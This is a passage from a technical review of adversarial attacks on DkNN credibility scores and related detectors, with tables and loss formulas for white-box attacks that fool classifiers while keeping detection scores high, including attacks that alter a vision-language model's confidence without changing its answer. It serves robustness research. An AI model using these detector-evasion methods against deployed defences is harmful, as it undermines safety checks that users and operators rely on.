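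The averages also make the comparison look more favourable to DkNN than it is. Softmax probabilities for legitimate MNIST images are nearly all close to 1, so a defender can set a very high threshold and reject an outlier whether it scores 33% or 90%. Credibility for legitimate images is much more spread out, so the threshold has to be low. A fair test would set each method's threshold so that both accept the same share of legitimate images, then compare how many outliers each accepts.

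Dziedzic and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022, adding Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, both methods accepted 95.6% of legitimate images, with a threshold of 0.974 for softmax and 0.05 for credibility. On the other datasets, both accepted about 90%.

| Network trained on | Outliers | Accepted by softmax | Accepted by DkNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 20.0% | 23.5% |
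| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 77.4% | 41.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% |

DkNN did better in four of the eight tests and worse in four. On notMNIST, where the 2018 averages were 6% for DkNN and 33% for softmax, softmax did slightly better. DkNN's results varied less. It let through between 23% and 45% of outliers, while softmax let through between 7% and 77%. That could make DkNN preferable if the defender doesn't know what kind of outlier to expect, but it is a much weaker advantage than the averages suggest.

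The rotated images gave a similar split. DkNN accepted far fewer than softmax on SVHN (16.5% against 53.5%) and Fashion-MNIST (25.1% against 67.5%), but slightly more on MNIST and GTSRB. Accepting a rotated image isn't always a mistake, since DkNN correctly classified 78.8% of the rotated MNIST digits it accepted.

On GTSRB, DkNN rejected 10% of legitimate images at a credibility threshold of 0.04, although the conformal guarantee allows only about 4%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, given several hundred calibration images. The calibration signs probably fitted the training data better than the test signs did, which would violate the guarantee's assumption that the two are exchangeable.

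### Tests against the three standard attacks

Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They then classified the altered images with the plain network and with DkNN, without rejecting any. The table gives the share each classifier got right, and the ℓ∞ limit for attacks that use one.

| Dataset | Attack | ℓ∞ limit | Plain network | DkNN |
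| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Fast gradient sign | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Fast gradient sign | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | Basic iterative | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
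| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack nearly always succeeded against the plain network, but DkNN recovered most of the correct labels. Papernot and McDaniel set the attack's margin κ to 0, so it could stop as soon as the wrong class's logit matched the correct class's. An image made this way has barely crossed the network's decision boundary, and its neighbours in the earlier layers still mostly have the correct label.

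The Carlini-Wagner changes were probably also much smaller than those in the other two attacks. On an MNIST network of the same design, Sitawarin and Wagner measured an average ℓ2 norm of 1.4 for Carlini-Wagner examples. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 norm of 7, although the actual norm for the other two attacks is lower because many pixels are already fully black or white. The 94.4% for Carlini-Wagner and the 16.8% for the basic iterative method were therefore measured on attacks of different sizes.

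The basic iterative method was the most effective attack against DkNN on all three datasets. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that the images it produces take on some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why these images often fool other models. They didn't test this hypothesis directly.

The way the attacks work supports at least part of it. On MNIST, the basic iterative method took 100 steps of 0.01 each. It keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which can move the image further into the wrong class, whereas nothing in the Carlini-Wagner attack's objective favours going further. The fast gradient sign method has the same limit on the size of the change but follows only the gradient at the original image, so it uses that change less efficiently.

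The neighbour counts fit this account too, since Carlini-Wagner examples had particularly few neighbours that matched the network's wrong prediction. Papernot and McDaniel propose measuring an attack's strength by the number of these matching neighbours. They argue that an attack that produces many of them is harder to detect and more likely to transfer to other models.

### How many attacked images would a threshold reject?

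DkNN still misclassified most of the images altered by the basic iterative method, so the defence depends on giving them low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel again used reliability diagrams, which showed that most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5. Under the fast gradient sign and basic iterative attacks, the plain network often gave its wrong answers a softmax probability above 0.9. Accuracy rose with credibility, so DkNN had correctly labelled most of the few attacked images with very high scores.

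A credibility below 0.5 isn't low enough to justify rejection, however. Papernot and Frosst report that scores for traffic signs attacked with the basic iterative method peaked at around 0.2. About a fifth of legitimate images can be expected to score below that, so a threshold high enough to reject the typical attacked sign could also reject one legitimate sign in five.

Dziedzic and colleagues measured the acceptance rates directly, using the thresholds from their outlier tests. They replaced the basic iterative method with projected gradient descent, the same attack with a random starting point.

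| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility threshold | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Legitimate images accepted | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Fast gradient sign images accepted | 37.3% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 41.7% |
| Projected gradient descent images accepted | 64.6% | 69.3% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Share of accepted projected gradient descent images labelled correctly | 1.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

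On SVHN, DkNN accepted images altered by projected gradient descent more often than it accepted legitimate ones, and nearly all the accepted altered images had the wrong label. The altered images had an average credibility of 0.378, well below the 2018 mark of 0.5 but far above the threshold of 0.08, so a low average credibility is compatible with a high acceptance rate.

DkNN was still better than softmax, which accepted at least 99.9% of the projected gradient descent images on every dataset. DkNN also accepted fewer fast gradient sign images than softmax, with the largest difference on SVHN (48.5% against 82.8%). Dziedzic and colleagues' own method, which tests differences in distance instead of counting labels, accepted 51.8% of the projected gradient descent images on MNIST but 92.9% on SVHN. They left out the check on distance from known examples for these tests.

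The comparison with 2018 is inexact because the 2022 paper describes its attack sizes in two ways. The main text gives ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN and GTSRB, but according to the appendix, the attacks used the 2018 settings. The re-test also leaves out the Carlini-Wagner attack, which DkNN had handled best.

The attacks in both sets of tests were built against the plain network, so the results show how well adversarial examples made for one classifier work against another that uses the same layers. An attacker who knows about DkNN could submit the same images or look for better ones within the same size limit. The 2018 accuracies are therefore upper limits on DkNN's accuracy against the best attack of that size, and the 2022 acceptance rates are lower limits on how often DkNN would accept images from such an attack.

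There was already reason to expect that an informed attacker would do better. Sitawarin and Wagner note that many of the detectors defeated by attackers by 2019 also looked for statistical anomalies in a network's hidden layers. Papernot and McDaniel included one attack aimed at the first layer's representation, but their main results come from attacks that ignored the neighbours. In 2019, Papernot and Frosst wrote that credibility can help to distinguish legitimate inputs from outliers and adversarial examples. They explicitly did not claim that the model had become robust, since the network itself was unchanged.

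## What happens when a white-box attacker aims at the nearest neighbours?

DkNN is much weaker against an attacker who aims at the neighbours it counts. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the neighbour votes with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can optimise. Their attack cut DkNN's accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44% without changing any pixel by more than 0.2. A credibility threshold of 0.1 rejected all but 28% of the altered images. An earlier adaptive test by Papernot and McDaniel had done far less damage, probably because the attacker's task was harder than necessary.

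### Imitating one training image

The 2018 test used what the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists as a feature adversary. Most attacks only try to change the predicted class. A feature adversary also tries to give the altered image the same internal representation as some other image, so that the network processes the two alike. The test had three steps:

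1. Take a test image x and find the training image of a different class whose first-layer representation is closest to that of x. This is the guide image, g.
2. Search for an altered image x′ that minimises ‖f₁(g) − f₁(x′)‖, where f₁ is the first layer's output, without moving any pixel by more than ε.
3. Give x′ to DkNN and check whether the label has changed.

The attack fooled DkNN on 19.6% of MNIST images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a limit of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel looked at a grid of examples and judged that the successful images were either ambiguous or now showed the wrong class to a person too. They concluded that an attacker often has to change what an image shows to fool DkNN, and questioned whether a norm limit is a good way to define a harmless change.

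The 19.6% is surprisingly low, because the basic iterative method, which ignores the neighbours, had fooled DkNN on more than 80% of the images in both datasets with smaller limits. The adaptive attack did worse despite its larger limit, so it is a poor measure of how well DkNN resists informed attackers.

### Why matching one image is harder than necessary

An image that exactly matched the guide's first-layer representation would also match it at every later layer, because each layer works only from the previous layer's output. It would therefore have the same 300 neighbours and the same credibility. But the first layer of the MNIST network outputs 12,544 numbers, and the attacker can adjust only 784 pixels, so an exact match probably requires reproducing the guide image. This may be why the successful images looked like another class.

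A partial match guarantees much less, because later layers can magnify any remaining difference. The attack's objective includes only the first layer, so it does not correct for this.

DkNN only counts the neighbours' labels, so the attacker can use any training images of the wrong class as neighbours. The attacker also doesn't have to win every layer. Suppose that an altered 7 still has 7s for all 75 of its first-layer neighbours and 60 of its second-layer neighbours, while the other 165 neighbours are 3s. DkNN labels the image a 3. With the invented calibration scores used earlier, the 135 votes for 7 would give a credibility of only 0.02, so the attacker would need more votes for 3 to pass a threshold of 0.1 than to change the label.

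### A smooth substitute for the vote

It is hard to build a gradient-based attack around the vote count because each vote is all or nothing. At each layer, a training image gets one vote if it lies within η, the distance from the input to its 75th-nearest neighbour, and none otherwise. A tiny change to the input usually leaves all 300 neighbours the same, so the vote count stays constant and its gradient is zero. When a neighbour does drop out, the count jumps, which gives no usable gradient either.

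An attacker can instead minimise the sum of squared distances to a set of training images from the wrong class. This objective has a gradient, but it pulls the input hardest towards the most distant images, which are the least likely to become neighbours. It also keeps pulling the input towards images that are already close enough to vote. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that all that matters about a training image's distance is whether it is below the threshold.

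They therefore replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a sigmoid curve, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αu)), where u is the training image's distance minus η. A value near 0 means that the image is close enough to vote, and a value near 1 means that it is too far away. The constant α controls how steep the curve is, and a very large α reproduces the original rule. With their choice of α = 4, the curve looks like this:

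| Distance minus threshold | Vote under the original rule | Smooth value | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 1 | No | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The slope is steepest at the threshold, so the search concentrates on training images that are close to gaining or losing a vote.

The attacker knows the network, the training set, the calibration set and settings such as k. The attack on an image x then works as follows:

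1. Choose the wrong class whose average training image is closest to x.
2. From that class, choose the 75 training images whose first-layer representations are closest to that of x. These are the guide points g₁ to g₇₅.
3. For each layer λ, set the threshold η_λ to the average distance between a training image and its 75th-nearest neighbour. Keep it fixed, since searching for neighbours at every step would be slow.
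4. Use gradient descent to find the change δ that minimises the sum below, while keeping δ within the norm limit and every pixel between 0 and 1.

Σ_λ Σᵢ σ(‖f_λ(gᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ)

Here f_λ is the output of layer λ, scaled to length 1 so that distance and cosine similarity give the same nearest neighbours. The sum has 300 terms, one for each guide point at each of the four layers. Each term is close to 1 if the guide point is too far away to vote, so the sum roughly estimates how many of the 300 votes the wrong label still lacks. That number is the label's nonconformity score, so reducing the sum tends to raise credibility. The estimate can be wrong because a guide point within η_λ still gets no vote if 75 other training images are closer.

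The attack enforces an ℓ∞ limit by writing each pixel as a tanh function, which keeps it within its allowed range. For an ℓ2 limit of ε, it adds a penalty, c · max(0, ‖δ‖² − ε²), and repeats the search, raising c after a success to favour smaller changes and lowering it after a failure. Each search takes up to 400 steps. To save time, the attack checks DkNN's label only at steps 320, 360 and 400.

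### Results on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN with the 2018 network and settings and compared their attack with two simpler ones. One was the guide-image attack from 2018. The other, which they call the mean attack, blends the image with the average training image of the nearest wrong class until the label changes. The perturbation sizes and credibilities given for each attack are averages over its successful attempts.

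| Attack | Limit | DkNN accuracy | Mean ℓ2 size | Mean credibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean images) | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Mean attack | None | 13.13% | 4.41 | 0.02 |
| Guide image | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Guide image | ℓ2 3.48 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smooth vote | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Smooth vote | ℓ2 3.48 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Smooth vote | Smallest ℓ2 change found | 0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |

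The smooth attack was far more effective than the guide-image attack under both norms. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, it reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero.

Credibility depended heavily on how much the attacker could change the image. When the attack looked for the smallest ℓ2 change, it fooled DkNN on every image, but the mean credibility was only 0.05 because the images had gained few more votes than they needed to change the label. Allowing ℓ2 changes of up to 3.48 raised the mean to 0.38. The ℓ∞ attack made changes of about the same ℓ2 size, but its mean credibility was only 0.10, probably because it couldn't concentrate the changes on the pixels that mattered most.

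Concentrated changes are also easier to see. Many of the ℓ2 attacks altered the digit meaningfully, for example by fading the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. The ℓ∞ attacks usually spread the change over the whole image without altering the digit's meaning. This weakens the 2018 conclusion, because an attacker can fool DkNN on most digits without redrawing them.

Much of this advantage seems to come from the later layers. The same method with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 only reduced the accuracy of a plain nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels from 95.74% to 85.14%. The attack may have been weak in that case, but one would expect this difference if later layers turn small pixel changes into large ones.

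### How many attacks pass a threshold of 0.1?

Sitawarin and Wagner then rejected every prediction with credibility below 0.1. Of the images altered by the smooth attack, 28% passed with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, and 43% with a limit of 0.3. If these shares refer to successful attacks, as the averages in the table do, the attacker gets a wrong label accepted for about 23% of all images at the lower limit and 43% at the higher. Without the threshold, the figures would be 83% and 100%, so rejection stops more than half of the successful attacks.

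The defence lowers clean accuracy to the 91.15% mentioned earlier, which they consider very low for MNIST. But the threshold rejected only between 7.68% and 8.85% of clean images, depending on how many of the misclassified ones it caught, and this is within the conformal bound of just under 10%. The loss therefore comes mainly from the choice of threshold, not from a fault in DkNN.

Sitawarin and Wagner expected a threshold to be even less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, because Papernot and McDaniel had found more legitimate images with low credibility there. But if the calibration images are representative, no more than about 10% of legitimate images should have credibility below 0.1 on any dataset. Harder data would more likely weaken detection, because an altered image could then pass with more neighbours whose labels differ from the predicted one.

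The threshold test covers only the ℓ∞ attacks, but the table gives a mean credibility of 0.376 for the ℓ2 attack with a limit of 3.48. Because credibility can't exceed 1, at least 31% of that attack's successful images must reach 0.1, and the true share could be much higher. A threshold of 0.376 would reject an image with average credibility for this attack, but could also reject more than a third of legitimate images.

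Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) call credibility "promising but not very effective currently" in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, the slides for a workshop talk. In the paper, they say that credibility may not be enough to stop adversarial examples, but that it detects them more reliably than softmax probability does. The 2022 re-test supports that comparison, at least for attacks that ignore the neighbours.

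An attacker could probably do better than these results suggest. Sitawarin and Wagner did little to tune the attack, and they designed it to find small changes rather than to raise credibility. They suggest that more guide points, more steps or a smaller η might increase the score. An attacker can also require high credibility, but this takes a larger change to the input.

### Stronger attacks since 2019

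The 2019 attack fixes its guide points and thresholds at the start, and both become less suitable as the attack changes the image. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner published a version that updates them during the search. It also pushes the image away from nearby training images of the correct class and starts some searches from images of other classes to avoid getting stuck.

On 100 MNIST digits, the older attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.99 to fool DkNN, and the newer one needed 1.75. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average of 1.40 against the same network without DkNN. DkNN therefore appeared to increase the required change by 43% under the older attack and 26% under the newer one. Even 26% may be too high, since neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change.

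*AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) got a gradient differently, by training a small neural network to predict what share of an input's neighbours belongs to each class. Standard attacks can then use this network's gradients in place of those the neighbour search lacks. The network was trained on the full set of shares as well as the winning label, because DkNN adds up votes across layers, and a class that narrowly loses the vote at one layer still gains votes towards its total.

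The effect is clearest for the basic iterative method. In 2018, this attack left DkNN with 16.8% accuracy on MNIST and 17.9% on SVHN. With the same settings but gradients from the small network, it reduced accuracy to 6.0% and 10.2%. The MNIST adversarial examples had a mean credibility of 0.46 and an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.0. Li and colleagues compare this credibility with the 0.10 from the 2019 ℓ∞ attack, but the 2019 ℓ2 attack had already reached 0.38 with a slightly larger perturbation.

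They also tested a much stricter threshold. Rejecting all inputs with credibility below 0.5 still let through 29% of their adversarial examples. It also turned away 48% of clean images, which is again within what the conformal guarantee allows.

Researchers have since shown that the 2019 attack can make a defended model look much stronger than it is. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, use a loss that compares the input's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the correct class with its similarity to those in each other class. They tested DkNN on CIFAR-10 with a network that had learned from adversarial examples during training, and allowed each pixel to move by 8 of its 255 brightness levels. These are DkNN's accuracies when it used one or both of two middle blocks of layers:

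| Layers used by DkNN | 2019 smooth-vote attack | AdvKnn | ASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

Tests with the 2019 attack overestimated accuracy by 14 to 26 percentage points compared with tests using ASK. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not credibility, so the table doesn't show how many of the wrong answers a threshold would reject. They also found that all 50 nearest neighbours of the clean image had the correct label in 87% of their failed attacks, but in only 23% of the successful ones.

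Similar methods work on newer systems. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attack detectors that use features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, to measure how far parts of an image lie from stored parts of normal images. To get a gradient, Khan and Krawczyk train a small network to predict the distance to the nearest neighbours, much as Li and colleagues did for the votes.

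An attacker can target some detectors directly, without a substitute. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied CIFAR-10 images altered so heavily that people can no longer recognise them, but the model still labels them correctly. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images, flagged all of them. This distance is differentiable, so the attacker can add it to the objective. With a small weight on the new term, detection fell to 0%, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time with changes of about the same size. A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity, the measure DkNN uses, flagged none of the altered images, even before the attacker added this term.

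## Can an attacker keep credibility high on purpose, and how large must the change be?

An attacker can keep DkNN's credibility high, but on MNIST this takes a much larger change than fooling DkNN does. In their 2020 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.75 to get a wrong label, and 3.39 to get a wrong label with a credibility of at least 0.275. Their search doesn't always find the smallest change, so smaller changes could be enough. Against a newer detection score on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attackers got a wrong label and evaded detection while changing each pixel by at most 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

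### The attacker's goal, counted in votes

An attacker facing a credibility threshold t wants the smallest change δ that makes DkNN give x + δ a wrong label j with a p-value of at least t. The threshold limits how many of the nearest neighbours DkNN finds can have a label other than j. On the MNIST network, the limit is about six of 300 neighbours for a credibility of 0.275 and none for a credibility of 1.

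If the limit is below 150, any wrong label that meets it has more than half the votes and is therefore the prediction. The attacker then only has to win enough votes for a single wrong label.

A limit of six dissenting votes is strict because it covers all four layers together. At least 69 of the 75 first-layer neighbours must therefore have the wrong label, and the 2019 attack usually left most first-layer neighbours in the original class. If a threshold allows 75 or more dissenting votes, the attacker can ignore the first layer.

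To get past a credibility threshold, an attacker must make DkNN give a wrong label with credibility above the threshold. The smallest change that does this is at least as large as the smallest change that produces a wrong label at any credibility, and raising the threshold can't make the required change smaller. The experiments are meant to measure how much larger it is.

### What high credibility cost on MNIST

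The 2020 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner minimises

Σ_λ Σᵢ max{wᵢ(‖f_λ(gᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖² − η_λ²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖²

The guide points gᵢ, layer outputs f_λ and voting distances η_λ are as in the 2019 attack. The weight wᵢ is 1 for guide points from a wrong class and −1 for those from the correct class. A term falls to zero once a wrong-class point is inside the voting distance, or a correct-class point is outside it, by a tiny margin Δ. The last term keeps the change small.

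Used this way, the attack produces images with very low credibility because it searches for the smallest change that alters the label. To get higher credibility, Sitawarin and Wagner changed only the rule for saving results. The search kept an altered image only if DkNN misclassified it and enough of its neighbours belonged to the wrong class.

The table gives the average ℓ2 changes. For scale, the last column shows how many pixels an attacker would have to switch from black to white to get the same norm.

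| Target | Attacker's goal | Mean ℓ2 change | Equivalent in switched pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | Wrong label | 1.40 | 2 |
| DkNN | Wrong label | 1.75 | 3 |
| Adversarially trained network | Wrong label | 2.83 | 8 |
| DkNN | Wrong label, credibility at least 0.275 | 3.39 | 12 |
| DkNN | Wrong label, credibility of 1 | 4.03 | 16 |

Requiring a credibility of 0.275 nearly doubled the change, and winning the last six or so votes added another 19%. Borji puts the ℓ2 norm of an MNIST digit at about 11, so a change of 4.03 is more than a third of the image's norm.

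A large change isn't enough by itself to keep credibility high. The mean attack from 2019 made larger changes on average than any in the table, but its adversarial examples had an average credibility of only 0.02. The attacker has to choose a change that alters the input's nearest neighbours.

Sitawarin and Wagner judged that changes of about 3.4 are clearly visible and contain some of the meaning of the wrong class. They concluded that credibility may be a good way to filter out ℓ2 adversarial examples on MNIST, but warned that a better attack or a better choice of guide points might prove them wrong.

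This supports Papernot and McDaniel's original argument that an attacker often has to change what an image shows, but only for strict thresholds. A threshold of 0.275 can reject more than a quarter of legitimate digits. Accepting only a credibility of 1 would reject about 45% of them, judging by the 2019 finding that around 55% of clean digits score between 0.9 and 1.

For the same reason, the table doesn't show that DkNN is harder to attack than the adversarially trained network, which learned from altered images. That network classified 96.5% of clean digits correctly without rejecting any. At a more practical threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.1, the average change needed to get past DkNN should be between 1.75 and 3.39, but Sitawarin and Wagner don't report it.

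### How much smaller could the change be?

A successful attack shows that the smallest sufficient change is no larger than the change it used. A smaller change might also work, so every average in the table could overestimate the smallest sufficient change.

There is one case where the size of the error is known. For a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training image in pixel space, an exact method can calculate the smallest change that alters the label. Sitawarin and Wagner ran this method on 200 handwritten 3s and 5s and compared it with their own attacks:

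| Method | Mean ℓ2 change | Excess over the true minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact calculation | 2.48 | – |
| 2020 attack | 2.75 | 11% |
| 2019 attack | 3.43 | 39% |

If the high-credibility search also overshot by 39%, the smallest change needed for a credibility of 0.275 would be about 2.45, still well above 1.75. But the overshoot could be larger for DkNN, because the network's layers make the search harder and the attack chooses its guide points by first-layer distance, then reuses them at every other layer. These weaknesses probably matter more when the attacker needs nearly all the votes than when it needs only enough to win.

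The averages for other classifiers suggest that the early layers account for much of the extra change needed against DkNN. The 2020 attack needed a change of 2.19 against a nearest-neighbour vote on raw pixels and 1.75 against DkNN. It needed only 1.52 when the vote used just the last convolutional layer, close to the 1.40 for the plain network. The comparison is imperfect because DkNN used 75 neighbours per layer and the other two nearest-neighbour classifiers used five.

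### Evidence from AdvKNN

*AdvKnn*, the 2019 attack by Li and colleagues, gives another estimate of the cost. Its gradients come from a small network whose training loss is mainly

Σₓ p(x) · (log p(x) − log q(x))

Here p(x) is the true share of an input's neighbours in each class and q(x) is the predicted share, so the loss is zero only when the prediction is exact. Li and colleagues add an ordinary classification loss, weighted by 0.3. The attack continues after the label has changed, so it can further increase the votes for the wrong class.

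Its average credibility of 0.46 at an ℓ2 change of 3.0 is not directly comparable with the 3.39 from 2020. Sitawarin and Wagner required every saved image to reach a credibility of 0.275, whereas an average of 0.46 can include many images that score far lower.

The test with a threshold of 0.5 is more informative. About half of clean digits have unanimous neighbours, so passing this test must require a unanimous or almost unanimous vote, and 29% of the adversarial examples passed.

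The size of those changes is uncertain. Li and colleagues report a "mean L2 distortion 0.3" for the examples in this test. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average of 1.40 just to fool the plain network, and the other average ℓ2 changes in their text are 1.49 and 3.0. They may have meant 3.0, the average change in the attack that reached an average credibility of 0.46, or an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

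If 3.0 is right, more than a quarter of the attacks received a nearly unanimous vote at an average size well below the 4.03 from 2020, so some digits need a much smaller change. This doesn't prove that 4.03 is too high for the average digit, because the digits that passed may have been the easiest to alter.

The 1.75 figure for a wrong label is probably not the minimum either. Li and colleagues report cutting DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 5.71% with a mean ℓ2 change of 1.49. The comparison is inexact because the two teams trained separate networks, and Li and colleagues' attack failed on some digits that may have needed larger changes.

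### Aiming at the label and the score together on ImageNet

A more recent experiment tests the same double goal on photographs, with a different score. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three signs that an input is unusual:

- The network's logits are low overall, after subtracting each class's average logit.
- A small change to a late layer's output would be enough to remove the leading class's advantage.
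- The prediction changes when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

The combined score is higher for more unusual inputs, and the defender sets the threshold to reject 5% of legitimate images. This amounts to using TriScore as the nonconformity score and rejecting images with conformal p-values below about 0.05, except that each image gets one score instead of one per label.

Their white-box attack increases the classification loss L and reduces the score S at the same time. At each of 40 steps, it scales both gradients to length 1 and moves the pixels in the direction given by the signs of

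∇L/‖∇L‖ − λ · ∇S/‖∇S‖

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the credibility score. At λ = 0, the attack ignores the detector. The table gives the share of 2,000 images that each network misclassified and the detector accepted, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 on the change to each image.

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
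| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best weight for each network, the attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images. Swin-T looked the safest against an attacker who ignored the score, with 16.3% of attacks succeeding, but it was the easiest to beat when the attacker accounted for it.

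The last two columns show that the two aims can conflict. At λ = 4, the attack puts so much weight on the score that it rarely changes the label. Its success rates are close to the networks' error rates on unaltered images, which range from about 15% to 24%, so most of these "successes" were probably images that the network would have misclassified anyway. Testing a few values between λ = 0 and λ = 4 takes little compute, and an attacker who skipped them might wrongly conclude that the detector works well.

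These changes are far smaller than those on MNIST. A change of 3.39 spread evenly over an MNIST digit would move each pixel by 31 brightness levels, compared with a maximum of 4 here. Smaller changes may be enough here because photographs give an attacker many more pixels to alter, or because TriScore relies on logits and a late layer, whereas DkNN also counts neighbours at the first layer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

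Khan and Krawczyk's attack on anomaly detectors is closer to DkNN, since their score is the cosine distance to the nearest stored image patch. They measured how often a defective product scores higher than a normal one, where 50% is chance. With four reference images per product type on the standard MVTec-AD dataset, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8 levels reduced this figure from 97.5% to 25.8%, so defective products usually scored lower than normal ones. Their detector uses only the final features of a pretrained model, so this result doesn't show how an attacker would fare against first-layer neighbours either.

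Some scores can stay high under attack even when the attacker doesn't target them. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), ordinary attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered the entropy of its predictions on most of 16 datasets. Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability, so the wrong answers looked more certain than the original ones. Ordinary attacks on DkNN usually lower credibility, but this advantage disappears once the attacker targets the neighbours' votes.

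### Changing the score without changing the answer

An attacker can also change the score without changing the model's prediction. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered the scores of correct ImageNet predictions and raised those of incorrect ones. If a step changed the predicted label, they tried a smaller step. They note that this needs smaller changes than an ordinary attack because the image never has to cross a decision boundary. Under their strongest attack on one network, EfficientNet, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong.

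In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues did the same to four models that answer questions about images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, but the model's whole written answer had to stay identical. They tested seven confidence scores on three sets of questions. Before the attack, a correct answer typically had a 72% to 83% chance of outscoring an incorrect one. After it, the chance was below 50% in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, score and question set, and usually 9% or less.

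That attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker who doesn't know this can assume that high-scoring answers are correct and low-scoring ones are wrong, then lower the high scores and raise the low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two scoring methods, and it also brought the chance below 50%, to between 26% and 46%.

They also simulated a system that rejects low-confidence answers, with a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test, where half the answers were correct, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

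The models had already made these mistakes, so the attacker had to change only the score, whereas an attacker usually has to cause the mistake as well. The result still shows that an answer and its score can change separately, even when both come from the same network. This could also happen with DkNN. Its label and credibility come from the same votes, but a class with at least 151 of the 300 votes is always the prediction, and credibility on MNIST varies from very low to 1 as that class's votes go from 151 to 300.

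Raising a credibility score may be harder than lowering it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) studies networks that average over many possible settings of their weights and use entropy to measure uncertainty. Making ordinary MNIST digits look uncertain was easier than making notMNIST letters look certain. The same is probably true of DkNN on MNIST, where a few neighbours with other labels lower credibility sharply, but a high score requires nearly all neighbours to share the predicted label. It may therefore be easier to make the defence reject legitimate inputs than to make it accept a wrong label.

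### Does credibility make attacks costlier?

On MNIST, an attacker probably does need a larger change to keep credibility high. The change needed for a credibility of 0.275 was 94% larger than the change needed for a wrong label, while the worst overshoot in the exact comparison was only 39%. A plausible reason is that an attacker who needs 294 of 300 votes has to replace nearly all the neighbours in the first layer, which responds to simple features of the image.

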